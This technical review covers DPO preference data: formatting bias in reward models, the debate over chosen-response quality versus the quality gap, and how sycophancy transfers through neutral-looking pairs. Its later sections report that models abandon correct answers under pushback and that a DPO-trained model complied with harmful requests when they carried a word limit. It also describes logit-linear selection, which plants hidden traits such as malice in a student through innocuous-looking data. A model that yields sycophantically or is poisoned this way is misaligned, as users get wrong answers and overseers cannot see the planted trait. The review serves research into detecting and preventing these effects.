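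A reward model can learn to prefer formatting from very little data. Zhang and colleagues removed responses with lists from a set of UltraFeedback pairs and trained a reward model on the rest. It preferred lists 51% of the time. When they added pairs in which only the chosen response had a list, equal to 0.7% of the data, the figure rose to 77.5%. Adding the same proportion of pairs for bold text raised the preference for bold from 57.5% to 88%. They then used their reward models to rank Llama-3-8B-Instruct's own responses and trained it with DPO on the best and worst of five. Its use of bold text and lists increased every time, even with the reward model trained on neither.

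Deleting every pair that contains the unwanted formatting works poorly. In a test of bold text and lists, it removed 57% of the pairs, and the reward model's accuracy on safety comparisons fell from 83.1% to 75.5%. A better remedy was to train the reward model with two scores, one for quality and one for formatting, and penalize any correlation between the quality score and the amount of formatting. This removed nearly all the bias and kept safety accuracy at 82.9%. But each feature needs its own correction, and *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) notes that developers usually find and fix such features one at a time.

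Moya and colleagues add ties instead. They take a chosen response, change its style but not its content, and make either version the winner with equal probability. Averaged over both orders, the gradient of the loss on a tie is

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\tanh\!\left(\frac{m}{2}\right)d$$

where $m$ is the margin the student gives one version over the other and $d$ is the difference in their style features. A student that is already indifferent to the change has $m = 0$ and learns nothing from the tie. A builder can therefore train once on the original data, measure $m$ for each candidate tie and keep those with the largest values in either direction. In their experiments, this reduced the reliance on style as much as random ties did, with fewer of them. The builder still has to know which features to change.

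### Checks before the full training run

The easiest check is to calculate how often the chosen response is the longer one. This share is also the accuracy of always guessing that the longer response was chosen, so 82% is a clear warning and 55% is not. It should be calculated separately for mathematics, code, chat and any other large domain, along with the median difference in length. Length filters can then remove the pairs with the largest differences.

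The next check is to train a style-only classifier for each domain. Its inputs can be simple counts of bold phrases, list items, headings, emojis and mathematical symbols, and the test prompts must be different from the training prompts. A score above 50% is normal, because better answers are often better laid out, so it helps to run the same classifier on a preference dataset that has already produced a good student and compare the scores. For problems with known answers, the builder can also restrict the test to pairs in which both responses are correct. If the classifier still separates them easily, differences in correctness can't explain the result.

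The last check needs a short pilot run with a small student. At several checkpoints, the builder logs reward accuracy on pairs the student has not seen and tests the student on benchmarks that need no judge. If accuracy climbs towards 100% while the benchmark scores stay flat or fall, the student has probably found a shortcut. Comparing the length and formatting of its answers before and after the run may show which one.

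## Whether the better response or the gap matters more

Two teams studied what makes a preference pair useful and reached nearly opposite conclusions. Pan and colleagues conclude that the result depends mainly on how good the chosen responses are. Geng and colleagues conclude that a quality gap between the chosen and rejected responses can drive learning even when the chosen responses are no better than the student model's own. Both teams used Tülu 3 8B SFT as the student in their main experiments. The answer affects how a builder should spend money, since strong chosen responses are expensive and weak rejected ones cost almost nothing.

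The argument that the chosen response matters more assumes that a student model can only move towards answers in its training data. Taking the best of more candidates widens the gap, but it also improves the chosen response, so gains attributed to the gap may come from better examples. On this view, the rejected response only has to be clearly worse than the chosen one, and making it even worse adds little.

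The case for the gap rests on experiments where the chosen responses were too weak to explain the improvement. SFT on weak models' responses made students worse, but DPO improved them when the same responses were paired with worse ones. Only the comparison with a worse response can explain the difference. Training with a 3-billion-parameter model's answers as the chosen responses also matched the results of the original Tülu 3 data, which should not have happened if the quality of the chosen responses set the limit.

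The quality of the chosen response and the size of the gap are hard to separate because the gap is the chosen response's quality minus the rejected one's. Improving only the chosen responses also widens the gap, so keeping the gap constant requires improving the rejected ones too.

### The distribution that DPO aims for

Theory helps here, because it gives the exact distribution that would minimize the DPO loss. Fix one prompt. Let $\pi_w(y)$ be the share of chosen responses that are $y$, and $\pi_l(y)$ the share of rejected ones. If the two sides are independent draws, response $a$ beats response $b$ with frequency $\pi_w(a)\pi_l(b)$, and $b$ beats $a$ with frequency $\pi_w(b)\pi_l(a)$. With $m = \beta[h(a)-h(b)]$ as the margin, these two responses contribute

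$$-\pi_w(a)\pi_l(b)\log\sigma(m) - \pi_w(b)\pi_l(a)\log\sigma(-m)$$

to the loss. This is lowest when $\sigma(m)$ equals the share of their meetings that $a$ wins, which means

$$e^{m} = \frac{\pi_w(a)\,\pi_l(b)}{\pi_w(b)\,\pi_l(a)}$$

Taking logarithms and moving everything about $a$ to one side shows that $\beta h(y) - \log(\pi_w(y)/\pi_l(y))$ has the same value for $a$ and $b$, and therefore for every response. Since $h$ is the log-ratio of student to reference, the solution is

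$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Pan and colleagues prove this with calculus on whole distributions. The pairwise argument above is closer to a short proof in *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution* (2025). The result does not depend on the Bradley-Terry model being true. SPIN's formula is the special case in which the rejected responses come from the reference model.

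In effect, DPO uses $\log(\pi_w/\pi_l)$ as its reward. Any feature more common among the chosen responses than among the rejected ones earns a positive reward, even if it has nothing to do with quality. This is why preference data built from two fixed models can have the dataset-wide style biases that Curci and colleagues describe, even when one model's responses really are better.

### Copying the chosen responses and going beyond them

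Suppose a trait, such as checking the result of a calculation, occurs in 30% of chosen responses, 10% of rejected ones and 20% of the reference model's, and that "has the trait" and "lacks the trait" are the only two possible responses. With $\beta = 1$, the weight for having the trait is $0.2 \times 0.3/0.1 = 0.60$ and the weight for lacking it is $0.8 \times 0.7/0.9 = 0.62$. Rescaling these weights to sum to one gives the student a 49% chance of showing the trait. Setting $\beta = 0.5$ squares the chosen-to-rejected ratios and raises that chance to 79%. Both figures are higher than the 30% rate in the chosen responses.

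The same calculation for other mixtures gives:

| Chosen | Rejected | Reference | Student, $\beta=1$ | Student, $\beta=0.5$ | Student, $\beta=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10% | 20% | 49% | 79% | over 99.9% |
| 30% | 20% | 20% | 30% | 42% | 98% |
| 30% | 25% | 20% | 24% | 29% | 76% |
| 15% | 5% | 20% | 46% | 74% | over 99.9% |
| 20% | 10% | 20% | 36% | 56% | 99.9% |

In the second row, with $\beta = 1$, the student ends at exactly 30%, matching the chosen responses, because the rejected distribution cancels the reference distribution and leaves only $\pi_w$. Pan and colleagues use this case to argue that it is unreasonable to expect a student much better than its chosen responses. But the cancellation requires both $\beta = 1$ and a rejected distribution that matches the reference one. At $\beta = 1$, the student shows the trait more often than the chosen responses do whenever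 the rejected responses show it less often than the reference model does, as in the first row. It falls short of the chosen responses when the rejected ones show the trait more often than the reference model does, as in the third. A smaller $\beta$ raises the result in every row, and Pan and colleagues used 0.1 in their experiments.

The fourth row is a small example of delta learning. The chosen responses show the trait less often than the student already does, so SFT on them would lower the student's rate towards 15%. DPO raises it to 46% because the rejected responses show the trait even less often.

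In the last row, the chosen responses are no different from the reference model's, so the whole signal comes from the rejected side. *Differential Information Distribution* (2025) derives a general version of this. If the chosen responses come from the reference model, then the target distribution $\pi^*$ and $\beta$ determine what the rejected responses have to look like:

$$\pi_l(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\pi^*(y)}\right)^{\beta}$$

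For a target of 36% and $\beta = 1$, this gives 10%, as in the table. So the ratio formula is symmetric in the two sides, and which one matters more depends on where they differ.

The choice of rejected responses can matter little. Suppose one set of rejected responses fails by repeating itself and another fails by switching to another language. If the chosen responses never do either, the ratio is close to zero for both kinds of failure, so replacing one set with the other changes the trained student very little.

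### When the rejected responses keep up with the student

Copying becomes the normal outcome if the student keeps writing new rejected responses as it trains. As noted with SPIN, this online form of DPO comes close to SFT on the chosen responses. For small $\beta$, Pan and colleagues show that

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} \approx \frac{\beta}{2}\,\nabla_\theta\left[\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} + \frac{\beta}{2}\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})\right]$$

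Here $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the student has moved from the reference model.

The ratio formula leads to the same place. Put the student's own distribution in the place of $\pi_l$ and solve, and training settles at

$$\pi_\theta \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}^{\,\beta/(1+\beta)}\;\pi_w^{\,1/(1+\beta)}$$

This is a compromise between the reference and the chosen responses. With $\beta = 0.1$, a chosen rate of 30% and a reference rate of 20%, the student ends at 29%. If the rejected responses instead come from the reference model and never change, the student ends at 98%. It goes far beyond the chosen responses only because the rejected ones don't improve along with it.

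The tests fit this theory well. The team also ran SFT and online DPO on prompts from Open Assistant 2, a collection of conversations written by volunteers, and the two methods scored 18.7 and 19.0 on AlpacaEval 2. Across this dataset and UltraFeedback, they never differed by more than 1.8 points on any of five benchmarks.

They take this as further evidence that the gap matters little, since learning continues while the gap shrinks. That is fair for online training, but the theorem does not cover delta learning, which uses a fixed set of weak rejected responses.

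### What the formula leaves out

Four idealizations stand between the ratio formula and a real training run:

- Plentiful data. The formula needs the frequency of every response to every prompt. A typical dataset has one pair per prompt, so the chosen response makes up 100% of one side and 0% of the other. The ratio is then infinite, and the loss has no minimum.
- Independent sides. A judge who picks the better of two responses breaks this assumption, because a mediocre response wins only when its partner is worse. Revisions break it too.
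- Training to the end. One pass over the data stops long before a student reaches the 99.9% in the table. The figures give a direction rather than a forecast.
- Responses that move separately. In a real network, shared weights tie them together.

The last assumption fails, which matters for this dispute because training can make the chosen response less likely along with the rejected one, an effect called likelihood displacement. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) points out that if both become less likely on average, the lost probability goes to responses outside the data. The logarithm also makes it easier to lower a response's log-ratio than to raise it. For a one-word answer with a probability of 0.01, the log-ratio can rise by at most 4.6, because the probability cannot exceed one, but it can fall without limit.

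The coverage theorem of Pan and colleagues rests on the same assumption. According to the theorem, training never changes the probability of a response absent from the data. This cannot be exactly right, because probabilities sum to one and changes elsewhere force some rescaling. The sensible reading is that the loss does not single out answers that no candidate model wrote. Pan and colleagues infer that a builder should ensure the data include excellent responses as well as clear preferences.

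That is good advice, but student models generalize beyond their training data, as the experiment with bold sections showed. Data that covers the right differences can sometimes replace data that covers the best answers.

### Changing one side at a time

Pan and colleagues tested their position by collecting five responses to each prompt and ranking them from best to worst with a Skywork reward model. They had 41,633 prompts from UltraFeedback and 4,603 from Open Assistant 2. One set of runs always used the best response as chosen and varied the rejected one. Another always used the worst as rejected and varied the chosen one. Each score is an average over three random seeds. These are the UltraFeedback results, with the gaps calculated from the published averages:

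| Chosen over rejected | Chosen score | Gap | AlpacaEval 2 | GSM8K | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | – | – | 12.7 | 76.8 | 74.3 |
| Best over high | −0.93 | 2.29 | 33.6 | 79.0 | 76.0 |
| Best over medium | −0.93 | 3.25 | 34.2 | 80.2 | 76.7 |
| Best over low | −0.93 | 3.97 | 34.5 | 80.8 | 76.9 |
| Best over worst | −0.93 | 7.61 | 36.5 | 80.4 | 77.4 |
| High over worst | −3.22 | 5.32 | 30.9 | 79.5 | 77.0 |
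| Medium over worst | −4.18 | 4.36 | 26.7 | 78.6 | 75.8 |
| Low over worst | −4.90 | 3.64 | 25.8 | 79.3 | 76.5 |

Varying the chosen response changed the AlpacaEval 2 score by 10.7 points, compared with 2.9 points for the rejected response. On Open Assistant 2, the ranges were 5.7 points for the chosen response and 1.7 for the rejected one.

The second comparison overstates the effect of the chosen response's quality, because the gap widened too. Comparing "best over low" with "low over worst" is fairer, since their gaps are almost equal. The pairs with better chosen responses still lead by 8.7 points, so chosen quality clearly matters for this benchmark.

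The gap still has some effect. When only the rejected response varies on UltraFeedback, scores for AlpacaEval 2, IFEval and MMLU all rise with each step towards a worse rejected response, although the paper describes no steady trend. The claim that better chosen responses improve every benchmark is also too strong, because the scores in the GSM8K column do not always rise.

In a further experiment, the team matched the conditions more closely by keeping the same chosen responses and swapping the rejected ones, so that only the gap would change.

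| What changed | Chosen score | Gap | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better chosen, wide gap | −5.15 → −2.98 | 3.45 → 3.54 | 24.3 → 33.0 |
| Better chosen, narrow gap | −6.59 → −3.56 | 1.49 → 1.34 | 21.3 → 28.4 |
| Wider gap, same chosen | −2.98 | 1.92 → 3.54 | 31.6 → 33.0 |
| Wider gap, same chosen | −3.56 | 1.34 → 4.51 | 28.4 → 29.2 |

For each point of reward, better chosen responses added 2.3 to 4.0 points on AlpacaEval 2, while a wider gap added 0.3 to 0.9. (The paper also reports that a wide gap scored 3.0 to 4.6 points higher than a narrow one, but the chosen responses in those comparisons also differ in quality.) Scores on the other benchmarks changed less but in the same direction. On GSM8K, better chosen responses added 0.7 and 2.8 points, while a wider gap made almost no difference.

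This is the best evidence for the importance of the chosen response, but it has two limits. First, a reward model defined quality and a judge scored AlpacaEval 2, so both may be biased toward the same kinds of answers. Second, the best responses were far better than the student's own chat answers, since SFT on them alone raised AlpacaEval 2 from 12.7 to 35.8. Imitation works under those conditions, but delta learning concerns the opposite case.

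Even here, DPO with the worst responses as rejected beat SFT on the same chosen responses on all five benchmarks. The gains included 0.7 points on AlpacaEval 2, 3.2 on MMLU, 3.3 on IFEval and 5.1 on TruthfulQA.

### Same chosen steps, different mistakes

An older experiment shows the rejected side making a much larger difference. Lahlou, Abubaker and Hacid (2024), in *PORT*, took the worked solutions in the GSM8K training set and used each correct step as a chosen response. They created the rejected step either by replacing its digits with random ones or by asking a weaker model for the next step and then scrambling the digits in its reply. They trained Falcon2-11B on the results:

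| Training | GSM8K | AQuA (algebra) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.7 | 31.5 |
| SFT on the correct steps | 55.4 | 30.7 |
| DPO, digits replaced | 58.9 | 35.0 |
| DPO, rejected steps from Llama 7B | 56.1 | 30.7 |
| DPO, rejected steps from Gemma 2B | 53.7 | 29.9 |

Every DPO run took its correct steps from the same solutions, yet GSM8K scores differed by 5.2 points, and one kind of rejected step left the student slightly worse than it was before DPO. Using three rejected steps for each correct one widened the difference to 7.9 points, with scores of 59.3 for replaced digits and 51.4 for Gemma.

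A step with the wrong digits differs from the correct one only in the mistake, while a step from Gemma also differs in wording and approach, which the student can learn from too. A scalar gap would miss this difference because both kinds of step are wrong. The models are old, and steps without digits were left out of the digit-replacement data, so the sets of prompts differed slightly. Still, the experiment suggests that the choice of rejected response matters even among bad ones.

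### Two kinds of gap in reasoning data

*Decomposing the Delta* distinguishes two meanings of "gap". The generator gap is the difference in ability between the models that write the chosen and rejected responses. The gap within a pair is the difference between its two responses. The same two models can produce pairs with very different gaps.

Researchers at Capital One trained Nemotron-8B, a reasoning model, on mathematics problems. To vary the generator gap, they took every rejected response from s1-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, and the chosen responses from six other models in turn, from s1-7B to Nemotron-49B. A judge rated the responses from 1 to 5 on five qualities, including factuality and step coherence (whether each step follows from the previous one). The average gap in step coherence between chosen and rejected responses grew from 0.96 with s1-7B to 2.08 with Nemotron-49B.

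Mathematics scores hardly changed as the chosen model improved. Scores on science questions and programming problems, which the training data did not cover, rose steadily. The researchers suggest that the student was already close to its limit in mathematics, and they attribute the gains in science and programming to the wider gap.

This experiment cannot show that the gap was responsible. With the rejected model fixed, every improvement in the chosen model raises the quality of the chosen responses and widens the gap by the same amount, so the result supports the position of Pan's team equally well. Similarity to the student may also have helped, because several of the stronger chosen models came from the student's family, and one was apparently the student itself.

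The team next tested whether a correct final answer is what separates a good response from a bad one. Nemotron-4B wrote all the responses to 3,500 problems, and the team built pairs from every combination of right and wrong answers. The student's initial mathematics average was about 71.1.

| Chosen | Rejected | Science average |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Incorrect | 57.26 |
| Incorrect | Incorrect | 57.09 |
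| Correct | Correct | 56.72 |
| Incorrect | Correct | 56.63 |

In mathematics, all four versions improved the student, with scores from 71.9 to 73.0. The usual arrangement, correct over incorrect, did best, and incorrect over incorrect did worst. In science, the two versions with incorrect rejected responses scored about half a point higher than the other two.

The team concludes that most of the signal lies in the quality of the reasoning rather than the answer. That would explain the results from pairs in which both answers are right or both are wrong. The results from the reversed pairs are harder to explain, because wrong solutions are unlikely to contain better reasoning than right ones on average. If training to prefer wrong answers still helps, some of the gain may come from a cause common to all four runs, such as exposure to this kind of text. Training on the same pairs with random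 labels would test that. Geng and colleagues saw the expected harm when they reversed their own pairs. A range of 1.1 points could also be due to chance.

The gap between the two responses in a pair was useful for choosing data. From 16,500 pairs with s1-32B as the chosen model and s1-3B as the rejected one, the researchers selected those with the widest gap on each quality. Training on 1,000 selected pairs raised scores by up to 2.0 points on easier mathematics and 2.3 on harder problems. With 5,000 pairs, the student scored within 0.65 points of the 60% it reached with the full set on the harder problems, and it outperformed full-set training on some tests. Step coherence was the most reliable basis for selection.

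The comparison is with the full set rather than with 5,000 random pairs, so part of this efficiency may not come from the selection. DPO often needs few pairs, as the early peaks in Olmo 3's training showed. The result is also in some tension with AIR, where the widest margins were harmful, though AIR used a far more mixed pool of models.

### A threshold and a plateau

The 21 pairings of Qwen models that Geng and colleagues tested come closest to reconciling the two positions. Gains rose with the gap between chosen and rejected responses, then leveled off. The original Tülu 3 data fit the same curve, even though many models wrote the responses and a judge ranked them. The chosen responses in that data averaged 4.44 out of 5, compared with 3.98 for those from Qwen 2.5 3B. Both datasets had gaps beyond the point where the curve flattens, which may be why the models trained on them performed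 equally well.

To study the chosen side, the team grouped the 21 datasets by chosen model and kept the best result in each group. They compared these with SFT on the same models' responses:

| Chosen model | SFT | DPO, with the best rejected partner |
|---|---|---|
| Much weaker than the student (1.5B) | No gain | Small gain |
| About equal to the student (3B) | Little or no gain | Large gain |
| Stronger than the student (7B to 72B) | Gains that grow with the model | Little more than with the 3B model |

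The quality of the chosen responses therefore matters for DPO up to roughly the student's own level. Chosen responses below that level limit the student's gain but do not prevent it.

Keeping only the best partner hides how much the rejected model matters. The 72B model supplied the chosen responses in the two datasets that made the student worse and in others that improved it, so the quality of the chosen responses alone can't determine the result.

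A visible gap between the two responses does not guarantee a gain either, because it helps only if it reflects something the student lacks. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* reports that search-model pairs lowered a stronger student's score by 1.3 points on MuSiQue, a test of questions that require several facts.

### What an experiment would have to separate

Much of the disagreement comes from testing different ranges. Both teams found that better chosen responses help when the existing ones are worse than the student's own. Both expect little learning when the chosen and rejected responses are nearly equal. Neither found much benefit from lowering the quality of a rejected response that was already clearly worse than the chosen one.

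The two studies disagree about whether improving the chosen responses still helps once they are better than the student's. Pan and colleagues saw continued gains on AlpacaEval 2, whereas Geng and colleagues saw a plateau in an average of 11 benchmarks, only one of which uses a judge to score chat. Both may be right if chat style keeps improving through imitation long after mathematics and knowledge have stopped. Their training also differed, as Pan's team used ordinary DPO with fixed settings for two passes, while Geng's used the length-normalized loss for one pass and tuned the settings. Tuning the settings separately for each dataset may reduce differences that fixed settings exaggerate.

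Settling this would take a grid of datasets built on the same prompts. A judge would first score the student's own responses as a baseline. The chosen responses would score at several levels below, at and above that baseline. At each level, the rejected responses would score lower than the chosen ones by several different amounts, and some would still be better than the student's. To keep style constant, one model could write every response and then add or repair a set number of mistakes. Each dataset would need its own learning rate, several seeds and an SFT run on its chosen responses.

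If, at a constant gap, scores on benchmarks with checkable answers kept rising as the chosen responses improved beyond the student's level, the conclusion Pan's team reached would hold beyond chat. If scores depended only on the gap once the chosen responses passed that level, the cheaper recipe would be enough for those skills. The datasets in which both responses are better than the student's would test whether training the model against good answers caused the one clear failure in the Qwen experiments.

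## How neutral-looking pairs can pass on sycophancy

The models that write the chosen and rejected responses also differ in how they behave in situations absent from the preference data, and a student model can learn some of that behaviour. The best-documented case is sycophantic agreement, which here means abandoning a correct answer when the user objects. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (August 2026), Blank, Ying and colleagues traced it to the preference data for Olmo 3's 7B instruct model.

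### Where the behaviour appears in Olmo 3

In their two-turn test, the model answers a multiple-choice question from MMLU, and the user then objects with one of 11 messages, such as "Are you sure?" or a claim that an expert says the answer is wrong. None of these messages proposes another answer. The team used 1,000 questions that every model in the study had answered correctly at first, so any change of answer is a mistake. The sycophancy rate is the share of answers that change, averaged over the 11 objections.

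| Model | Sycophancy rate |
|---|---|
| After SFT | 12.5% |
| After DPO on the full preference data | 31.6% |
| After the final reinforcement learning | 33.0% |
| After DPO on the judged pairs only | 21.1% |
| After DPO on the size-ranked pairs only | 38.1% |

(The paper's text gives 35% for the last figure.) The rate more than doubled at the DPO stage, and the pairs that ranked Qwen3 32B above Qwen3 0.6B caused most of the increase. The model's accuracy on all of MMLU rose only slightly, from 56.3% to 57.5%, so forgetting the facts does not explain why it changed its answers.

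The rate depended heavily on how the objection was worded. After DPO, it was 0% with one of the 11 messages and 92.1% with another. Blank and colleagues also tried six messages that named a specific wrong answer. The SFT model already gave in to these 97.5% of the time, and DPO left that figure almost unchanged. The tendency to yield therefore existed before DPO, which extended it to objections that the model had mostly resisted.

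### The ratio of the two models' rates

To find out what determines the student's rate, the team generated new responses to the prompts of the size-ranked pairs. They used nine models from the Qwen3, OLMo 2 and Llama 3 families, always pairing two models from the same family, and trained 15 further students. The table shows a selection, with log-ratios calculated from the published rates:

| Chosen over rejected | Chosen model's rate | Rejected model's rate | Log-ratio | Student's rate |
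|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B over 0.6B | 13.6% | 0.6% | 3.1 | 38.1% |
| Qwen3 14B over 0.6B | 5.3% | 0.6% | 2.2 | 36.5% |
| Qwen3 32B over 14B | 13.6% | 5.3% | 0.9 | 15.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B over 3.2 1B | 44.9% | 24.2% | 0.6 | 22.2% |
| OLMo 2 7B over 32B | 46.4% | 27.1% | 0.5 | 17.9% |
| Qwen3 14B over 4B | 5.3% | 6.7% | −0.2 | 24.5% |
| OLMo 2 32B over 7B | 27.1% | 46.4% | −0.5 | 11.9% |
| Llama 3.2 1B over 3.1 8B | 24.2% | 44.9% | −0.6 | 5.1% |
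| Qwen3 0.6B over 32B | 0.6% | 13.6% | −3.1 | 0.6% |

The chosen model's own rate predicts the student's rate poorly. OLMo 2 7B gives in more than three times as often as Qwen3 32B, yet it produced a much less sycophantic student. The first student in the table was far more sycophantic than either model that wrote its data. The natural logarithm of the ratio of the chosen model's rate to the rejected model's, $\ln(s_C/s_R)$, is a much better predictor, accounting for about three quarters of the variation between students ($R^2 = 0.76$).

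Blank and colleagues chose this measure because DPO in effect rewards the log-ratio of the chosen and rejected models' probabilities, and they use the ratio of sycophancy rates as a stand-in. The prompts almost never contain objections to correct answers, the case in which this substitution would follow directly. The student must therefore be generalizing from ordinary responses, and the formula doesn't explain how.

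Model size is a plausible alternative to the ratio as an explanation, because larger models are often more sycophantic. Under a rule based only on size, the student's rate should rise above 12.5% if the larger model wrote the chosen responses and fall below it if the smaller one did. Counting the original pair, this rule predicts the direction correctly for 14 of the 16 students, and so does the sign of the log-ratio. The two rules fail on different pairs. Qwen3 14B is slightly less sycophantic than Qwen3 4B, but choosing its responses doubled the student's rate, as the size rule predicts. The OLMo 2 results fit the ratio better, since the smaller model is the more sycophantic one there, although one of the two students moved by only 0.6 points. The correlation is strong, but 16 students from three families aren't enough to fully separate the effect of sycophancy from that of other things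 that change with size.

### Swapped labels, another student and other losses

The reversal test, in the last row of the table, uses the same prompts and responses as the first row but swaps the labels. The student's rate fell from 35% (38.1% in the results table) to 0.6%, so neither the prompts alone nor exposure to Qwen's text can be the cause. Swapping the labels is not a remedy, though, because the student's MMLU accuracy dropped to 39.3%. This was partly because it wrote long answers that reached the test's token limit before naming an option.

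The effect also appeared in a second student, Tülu 3 8B. The 
official model's DPO data came from many models and a judge, and its sycophancy rate fell from 11.4% to 7.0% during DPO. When Blank and colleagues kept the prompts but replaced the responses with those of Qwen3 32B and Qwen3 0.6B, the rate rose to 27.0%. Training Tülu 3 on Olmo 3's full preference data gave 28.6%. The official model's result shows that DPO can improve a model without making it more sycophantic.

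In the replication, training on the new pairs made the model more willing to drop its answer when challenged in general terms but less willing to accept a specific wrong answer. When objections named a wrong answer, the Tülu 3 SFT model gave in 71.4% of the time, while the students trained on the new data gave in only about 60% of the time. The headline figures leave out this second effect, and "more sycophantic" is too broad a description of the result.

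The team then trained the Olmo 3 SFT model on the same preference data with six other losses that contrast good and bad responses, and with SFT on the chosen responses alone:

| Training | Sycophancy rate | Second answers that could not be read |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on chosen responses | 21.3% | 0% |
| DPO | 31.6% | 6% |
| APO-Zero | 32.4% | 11% |
| KTO | 33.6% | 14% |
| SimPO | 39.2% | 7% |
| IPO | 42.4% | 27% |
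| ORPO | 44.1% | 0.1% |
| APO-Down | 44.5% | 49% |

The rates leave out unreadable answers, so the figures for APO-Down and IPO are weak evidence. The other methods' figures still show that the problem isn't specific to DPO. SFT produced slightly less than half the increase that DPO did, so imitation also passes on some of the sycophancy. This comparison is rough because SFT used a learning rate five times as high.

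### Looking for the behaviour in the pairs

A builder who read this dataset would find nothing wrong with it. Only 4% of the examples have more than one turn, and an example of a model giving in to an objection needs at least two. Blank and colleagues searched the 10,000 multi-turn conversations for phrases that users write when they correct a model. A broad search returned 2,453 conversations, most of them false alarms, and a narrower one returned 257. A model then flagged 11 of these as corrections about facts. None of the 11 shows a model abandoning a correct answer. Typically, the user asks for something the previous response missed, both final responses comply, and the chosen one is better written or more complete.

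*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (November 2026) also examines Olmo 3's preference data and reports similar results. Judges and several refined probes found very little sycophancy in the responses, and removing 30,000 pairs flagged by a probe reduced the behaviour only slightly more than the baselines did.

### Tracing a behaviour with a probe

Even if no single pair looks suspicious, some pairs might still contribute much more than others. Xiao and Aranguri (2026) developed a way to find such pairs in Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*. Goodfire is a company that studies the internal workings of models. The method uses activations, the numbers a network computes internally as it processes text:

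1. Collect prompts on which the model behaves differently before and after DPO. Run both responses through the SFT model and average the activations over each response.
2. Subtract the average for the old response from the average for the new one, and average the result over all the prompts. This gives a direction for the change in behaviour, $v_{\text{behaviour}}$.
3. For each preference pair, subtract the rejected response's average activations from the chosen response's, which gives $v_{\text{pair}}$.
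4. Rank the pairs by the cosine of the angle between the two directions:

$$\text{score} = \frac{v_{\text{pair}} \cdot v_{\text{behaviour}}}{\|v_{\text{pair}}\|\,\|v_{\text{behaviour}}\|}$$

A high score means that preferring the chosen response pushes the model in the direction it actually changed. The builder removes the highest-scoring pairs and trains again.

Xiao and Aranguri tested this on a fault that DPO had introduced into OLMo 2 7B. The model had learned to comply with harmful requests when they came with a formatting instruction. It always refused to write a message spreading false information about a competitor, but it complied 95% of the time when the request included a 50-word limit. The SFT model still refused with the limit added.

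| Change to the 378,000 pairs | Reduction in harmful compliance |
|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 highest-scoring pairs | 63% |
| Swap the labels of those pairs | 78% |
| Remove all pairs involving four of the 20 generating models | 84% |

Removing the flagged pairs did not make the model worse at mathematics or instruction following, though it refused slightly more harmless requests. Swapping labels slightly reduced its accuracy in mathematics. The last option discards much more data, over a third of the pairs if all 20 models contributed equally. Scoring the dataset cost about $30 with the probe, $320 with a gradient-based method and $500 with a judge. The probe also worked best when 30,000 pairs were removed.

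In this case, the probe made the cause visible. In the five top-ranked pairs, the chosen response contained something crude or hurtful and the rejected one was a refusal. By contrast, Blank and colleagues removed up to 60,000 of about 260,000 pairs and still could not reduce the rate of sycophancy in Olmo 3.

They conclude that the signal is spread across the dataset. That is plausible, but their probe differs from the original. Their formula takes each response's activations from the model that wrote it, whereas Xiao and Aranguri ran both responses through the SFT model. The newer study's direction therefore also includes every general change that DPO made to the network's activations, which could blur the ranking.

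### Selecting pairs with a system prompt

The second method, logit-linear selection, comes from Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*. They designed it to plant a trait, but the same scores can show which pairs favour one. The builder writes a system prompt $s$, an instruction placed before the conversation, that describes the trait. A teacher model then scores each pair by how much this instruction increases its preference for the chosen response:

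$$w = \log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x, s)}{\pi(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x, s)}{\pi(y_l \mid x)}$$

If the instruction makes the chosen response slightly more likely and the rejected one slightly less likely, the score is positive. A student trained on the highest-scoring pairs should then behave as if it had received the instruction, even though it never did.

The explanation rests on an observed regularity in language models. The log-probability of a response is roughly the product of two vectors, one that depends on the system prompt and one that depends on the prompt and response:

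$$\log \pi(y \mid x, s) \approx \langle \phi(s),\, \psi(x,y) \rangle$$

An instruction therefore corresponds to a direction, and nearly every pair points slightly towards or away from it, whatever the pair's subject. These small pushes add up over many pairs. Suppose each pair's push towards a trait varies randomly, with an average of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 1. About 50.8% of pairs then point towards the trait, which no reader could distinguish from chance. But 25,000 such pairs add up to an expected push of 500, with a standard deviation of only about 158.

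Shetty (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data and the Theory Behind Them*, a lecture by one of the paper's co-authors, describes the experiments. OLMo 2 7B scored an ordinary preference dataset, and the team kept the top tenth after removing examples directly related to the trait. Students trained on these selected pairs began to:

- mention a particular animal in unrelated answers, such as an elephant in advice on budgeting, although no training example mentioned that animal
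- answer in a foreign language after training only on English text
- give answers in keeping with an evil ruler who wants to subordinate humanity.

The selected pairs also worked on students from other model families. In earlier experiments on hidden transfer, a student learned a love of owls from a teacher's lists of numbers, but Anthropic reports that students with a different base model from the teacher's did not reliably pick up the preference.

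In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) repeated the selection with a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model as the teacher. They picked 25,000 of 740,000 pairs to transmit either sycophancy or malice, and trained five students, four of them unrelated to the teacher. The selected pairs increased the intended trait more than a random subset did.

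Blank and colleagues found that logit-linear selection had little effect on sycophancy when they applied it to Olmo 3's size-ranked pairs. Their instruction told the model to yield to social pressure, and it raised the share of answers the SFT model changed from 22.6% to 38.6% on a separate set of questions. Yet students trained on the top 25,000 pairs were less than 3 points more sycophantic than students trained on 25,000 random ones. With Olmo 3's own training settings there was no difference, and removing the top 25,000 pairs from the data did not reduce sycophancy either. The same selection did raise sycophancy on the ordinary preference dataset that Aden-Ali and colleagues had used.

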